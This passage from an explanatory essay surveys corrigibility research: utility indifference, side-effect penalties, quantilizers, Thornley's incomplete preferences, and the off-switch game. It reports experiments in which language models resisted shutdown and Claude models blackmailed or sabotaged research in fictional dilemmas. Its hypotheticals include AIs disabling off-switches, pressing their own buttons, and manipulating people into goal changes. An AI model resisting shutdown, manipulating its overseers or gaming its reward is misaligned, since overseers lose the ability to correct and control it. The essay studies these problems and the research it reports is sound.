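where f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed, a₁] − E[U_S | pressed, a₁].

Here E[U_N | not pressed, a₁] is the normal utility the AI expects after taking a₁ if nobody presses the button. When somebody does press it, the first part of f adds this amount, and the second part subtracts the utility the AI expects from shutting down. The AI's expected utility after a₁ is therefore the same whether or not somebody presses the button, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. After a press, the AI's second action can't affect f, so the AI chooses the action that does best under U_S, which is to shut down.

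But this AI also has no motive to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for the cranes on the building site. Programming them to stop when someone presses the button would lower its utility by 0.01. To encourage the AI to do so, the designer has made U_S penalise runaway cranes by 1,000.

| | Cranes obey the button | Cranes ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
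| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Payment f(a₁) | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9.99 | 10 |

The AI lets the cranes ignore the button, because the payment exactly cancels the penalty, however large the penalty is.

The formula also gives the AI a reason to press its own button. Suppose it will get 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the AI gets 10 in those cases. Since the payment for shutdown is calculated from the cases where the button isn't pressed, it also rises to 10. The AI now expects 10 units however the coin lands, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

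The coin example supports the critics' complaint, because the AI pursues the payment as a goal. The crane example shows a different problem, in which the designers wanted the AI to act exactly as U_N recommends until someone presses the button, but also to spend some effort keeping the button working. These requirements conflict, though a designer who understands utility functions could still ask for both. Soares and colleagues recognise the conflict and think it is harder to fix than the coin problem, which a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve.

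Later work narrowed down when the technique is safe. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that an AI might take its shutdown button apart if it had even a slight use for the parts. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can be enough under certain assumptions, including that people stay vigilant and can still shut down any helpers the AI creates. The technique is therefore most useful when someone else is protecting the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires the AI itself to want to preserve the switch. By that standard, LessWrong's *utility indifference* is right that Armstrong's report posed the problem without solving it.

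*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is for people to shut it down. It could still be useful if people agreed to shut it down once it had finished a job. If it secretly became able to break out of its controls, it would use that ability to switch itself off, which would alert its owners. The danger is again that it might threaten people to make them shut it down, although Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this.

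Other proposals rank the goals by priority. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), an AI has several utility functions, and no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. The paper proves that such an AI accepts correction in a model with a single decision. It also proves that an AI can accept correction without benefiting people, and vice versa.

### Penalising side effects

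A second kind of edit is supposed to stop an AI from causing damage on the way to its goal. Designers can't list everything a robot shouldn't break, so they try to penalise large changes of any kind. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) writes the result as

U = u − μR,

where u is the utility of the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. The paper puts an upper limit on u, since otherwise the AI could do enormous damage whenever the task paid well enough.

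The AI now has an incentive to keep the penalty R low, and some ways of doing so may be bad. Suppose Ruth asks a robot for coffee, and R counts every difference between the kitchen now and when the robot started. Ruth has just made toast. Eating it would change the kitchen, so the robot can lower its penalty by taking the toast away from her.

The designer could instead compare the kitchen with how it would have been if the robot had never acted. The robot would then let Ruth eat, but it would also have a reason to undo its own work. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without them, so an unbroken vase counted as a side effect. After collecting the reward, they put the vase back on the belt to break.

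*Attainable utility preservation*, the method that this paper introduced, handles both cases. At each step it compares the agent's action with doing nothing *at that step*. It also measures impact by how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) and *Low impact agency* (2023) set out the formula, which we can write as

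adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(s, nothing).

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent would do at the i-th other goal if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

Suppose a robot can reach its destination by shoving a crate into a corner, where it will get stuck, for a reward of 5, or by walking round the crate for a reward of 4. If the robot does nothing, it could score 12 on a second goal and 8 on a third, a total of 20. After it shoves the crate, it could score 12 and 2, a total change of 6. After it walks round, it could score 12 and 7, a change of 1. With λ = 10, the adjusted rewards are 5 − 10 × 6/20 = 2 for shoving and 4 − 10 × 1/20 = 3.5 for walking round, so the robot walks round.

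If Ruth is about to eat her toast, she will eat it whether or not the robot does anything, so the robot gets no penalty for letting her eat. Once the robot has rescued a vase, the vase will stay safe if the robot does nothing, so the robot has no reason to put it back. The 2019 paper tested several versions of the penalty in small grid worlds. The table shows which ones avoided each kind of bad behaviour.

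| Penalty | Trapping the crate | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Interfering with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change since the start | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change from never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only losses of ability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

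The off-switch result is the most surprising. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more afterwards, so its ability to pursue the other goals rises. A penalty only for losses would not discourage this, but attainable utility preservation does because it penalises gains as well.

However, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making changes that people would welcome. The choice of other goals seems to matter less than one might expect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that preserving the ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects in more complicated settings.

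The agent still wants a low penalty, however, and a clever one might find another way to get it. Armstrong has described an agent that builds a powerful helper and then limits its own abilities. The helper can do whatever the agent's main goal requires, while the agent's own ability to pursue the other goals barely changes. Attainable utility preservation removes two bad ways of lowering the penalty, but it hasn't been shown to remove them all. It is an incomplete solution, though its inventors did design it around what an agent would do to lower its score.

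### Enough paperclips

A third edit is to cap the utility an AI can get. Suppose a factory AI has a utility of 1 if it has made at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It makes a million and is 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly. Recounting them would make it 99.99 per cent sure and raise its expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999. Nothing else matters to it, so it will recount even if that uses up the whole factory. It could then build better cameras, in case the ones it used for counting were faulty.

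With the cap, this AI won't risk a likely million paperclips for a small chance of a trillion, just as Ruth won't take similar gambles if her utility function for long lives is bounded. But the cap limits only the gambles the AI will take, and a designer who hoped it would also limit the AI's effort would have made the mistake that critics describe. Subtracting 0.001 units of utility for each factory the AI uses would stop the recount, because the recount would gain the AI only 0.0009. The AI would then have a reason to use resources that don't count as factories.

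A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough, say one with an expected utility of at least 0.99, so it doesn't need to recount. But turning the whole planet into cameras is also good enough, and the rule gives the AI no reason to avoid it. Building a second AI to maximise the number of paperclips would also be good enough, and might be one of the easier plans to carry out.

### Changing how the agent chooses

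A satisficer has the same utility function as a maximiser but uses it differently. The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, goes further in this direction. It starts with a range of plans that a person might plausibly come up with, each with a probability, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top, such as the best 10 per cent.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans people come up with would be a disaster. A maximiser might choose a disastrous plan every time, if an error in its utility function ranks that plan first. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 10 per cent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing one, because even if every disastrous plan is in that top tenth, they make up only 1/10,000 ÷ 1/10 = 1/1,000 of it. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what is wrong with the utility function.

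This protection weakens with use. If each decision carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent decisions is about 63 per cent. The protection also depends on starting from plans that are mostly safe, and few such plans may work for a task that no person has managed.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed *aspiration-based* agents, which aim for a particular expected result instead of the highest one. An agent asked for 100 paperclips might have one plan that makes 80 on average and another that makes 130. It could choose the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 130 = 100. The agent gains nothing by making more than 100 or by becoming more certain of its count. But a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 paperclips also averages 100, so the target alone doesn't rule out reckless plans. Because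 many plans can meet the target, Heitzig's group uses separate safety criteria to choose among them.

The complaint that every added term becomes a goal assumes that the agent maximises. A quantilizer uses a function to score plans but often picks a plan that scores lower than another available one, so the function isn't its utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. If a designer adds a badly defined penalty to the score, the quantilizer will choose somewhat worse plans, but it won't search for the most extreme way to exploit the definition.

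### Leaving preferences incomplete

Thornley, who argued that rational agents needn't rank every pair of options, has used the same idea to design AIs that accept shutdown. In 2024 he proved a theorem about why this is hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that the theorem concerns agents that plan ahead, satisfy some fairly standard axioms, and care about tampering with a shutdown button only for its effects. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to get after a press.

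The utility compensation in Armstrong's proposal is meant to produce an exact tie between the two, which would avoid both problems. But any small improvement to one side breaks a tie, whereas a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, can remain after such an improvement. Thornley proposes training AIs to have such gaps between any two futures in which they run for different lengths of time, however good or bad those futures are. They would have ordinary preferences between futures of the *same* length, which would make them useful.

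With a few further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions affect the chance of each length. Suppose it makes paperclips and can leave its button alone or jam it.

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping early | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Jam the button | 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 8.4 |

A maximiser jams the button because doing so raises its average output from 7 paperclips to 8.4. Thornley's agent doesn't jam it, because jamming would leave it with fewer paperclips however long it runs. It would also leave the button alone if it wanted something far more harmful than paperclips, which is the main attraction of the proposal. By the same reasoning, though, it wouldn't give up a paperclip to repair a broken button, so people would still have to maintain the button.

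To train such agents, researchers give them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and keep them from remembering their earlier choices, so the agents learn to vary their choice at random. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues in which agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The trained agents chose each length nearly equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible at each length.

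Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100, but one that picks each length half the time averages 50.5. The loss grows with the number of coins in the long game. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins collected. The loss matters less when people decide how long an AI should run, but it would be serious for an AI whose job was to keep something going, possibly including itself.

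Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows how hard shutdown would be in practice. A dog that would like to eat something disgusting may still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an AI that cares about people's wishes may prefer a history in which it obeys a request to one in which it disobeys, even if everything else is the same. The theorem assumes that the AI has no such preference. Thornley avoids relying on one because he thinks it would be difficult to train. Avoiding shutdown by manipulating users counts as resistance, while avoiding it by pleasing them doesn't, and telling the two apart requires a good grasp of what people want. A gap between short and long futures is much simpler to specify.

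### An AI that is unsure of its own goal

Another approach is to make an AI uncertain about which utility function it should maximise. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a person but knows it may be wrong about what that is. Suppose it has a plan with a 60 per cent chance of helping Ruth by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of harming her by 10. Carrying out the plan is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. But if it waits for Ruth to decide, and she switches it off exactly when the plan is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot has an incentive to keep Ruth's switch working, which a robot that was merely indifferent to being switched off would lack.

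This motive depends on the robot's doubt and on Ruth's judgement. Suppose the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, while Ruth judges plans correctly 95 per cent of the time. Acting is now worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so the robot goes ahead without her. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that such an agent may ignore a shutdown command when it thinks the person is likely to choose badly.

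Ignoring Ruth is good for her if the robot is right about what she wants. The danger is that its way of learning this could be wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that must maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its designers told it to investigate what satisfies people, so it is uncertain about that but not about the instruction itself. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

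*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a related risk for agents that let people change their goals. If such an agent expects to score higher after a change, it has a reason to manipulate people into making that change. Uncertainty therefore helps most while an AI still has a lot to learn and is learning from the right evidence.

### Choosing values for a new agent

Yudkowsky's saying that the utility function is "not up for grabs" is about an agent that already has values. It doesn't rule out these edits, because a designer choosing the first utility function for a new AI isn't asking it to give up anything. Yudkowsky co-wrote *Corrigibility*, which compares several functions that a designer might choose.

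The designers can also fairly say that a failed edit doesn't prove they were confused. Soares and colleagues derived the failures of indifference from the same formula that made the AI indifferent, which was possible only because they treated the payment as part of what the AI would pursue. The complaint is fair when someone adds a cap or a penalty and assumes that the AI will act on the intention behind it.

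This defence works only before the AI starts running. Once the AI has a utility function, it has the same reason to resist changes to it that Gandhi has to refuse the pill. It may try to stop its designers from correcting a mistake in the function, even if it knows what they meant to write.

### When nobody writes the function

All of this assumes that someone writes the utility function and the AI then maximises it. Developers don't build today's language models that way. They train them on text and examples, and then use *reward*, a signal that strengthens whatever led to a good result. Alexander Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, argued in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that a system trained with reward need not want reward, or whatever the reward was for. Suppose people reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward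 strengthens the patterns of thought active at the time, such as "if there's rubbish nearby, pick it up". The robot could become very good at tidying without ever thinking about reward.

Even when the reward is specified correctly, the trained system may also pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

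Researchers disagree about how far training determines an AI's goals. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár analysed agents that are equally likely to learn any goal that would have earned full reward in training. In some new situations, an agent with nearly any of those goals would avoid shutdown, because shutdown is only one of many states it could find rewarding. Thorstad replies that trained systems don't learn like this. Someone who has learned not to steal can easily decide whether to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one, and an AI that has learned general concepts can also apply them to new cases. This is a good objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but it doesn't establish which general lesson an AI will learn.

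Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models that have since been overtaken, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models *how* to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance. Some of what looked like a drive for self-preservation was probably confusion about the task. These models have no entry for the utility of shutdown, so nobody could have corrected the resistance by changing that entry from 0 to 10.

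Developers instead describe the values they want and train models towards them. Anthropic does this in ordinary prose in *Claude's Constitution*, and admits that its AI, Claude, may not always live up to the document. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of bringing Claude's behaviour closer to those values. They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

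The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced its misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI faced no dilemma itself but gave thoughtful advice to a user who did. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader check of its behaviour than the models trained on dilemmas similar to the test.

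In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the documents a model is trained on first can also change what it learns later. Models trained on documents about different sets of intended values could end up with different values even after identical further training. The examples and rewards in that later training are therefore not enough to predict what a model will come to value.

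Training can therefore influence values well beyond the cases it covers, but a low rate of misbehavior on one test is weak evidence that it has done so. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models trained with the broader methods. An older model was also more likely to sabotage research when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude, which fits the evidence from Gemma that a model's preferences depend on the character it is playing.

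Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about alignment training at Anthropic. He writes that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' successes. They too found that the most direct method had the narrowest effect, and with their documents and stories the model still resorted to blackmail in about a fifth of cases. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from their words why they acted. His team is now working on ways to find out from the models' internal activations.
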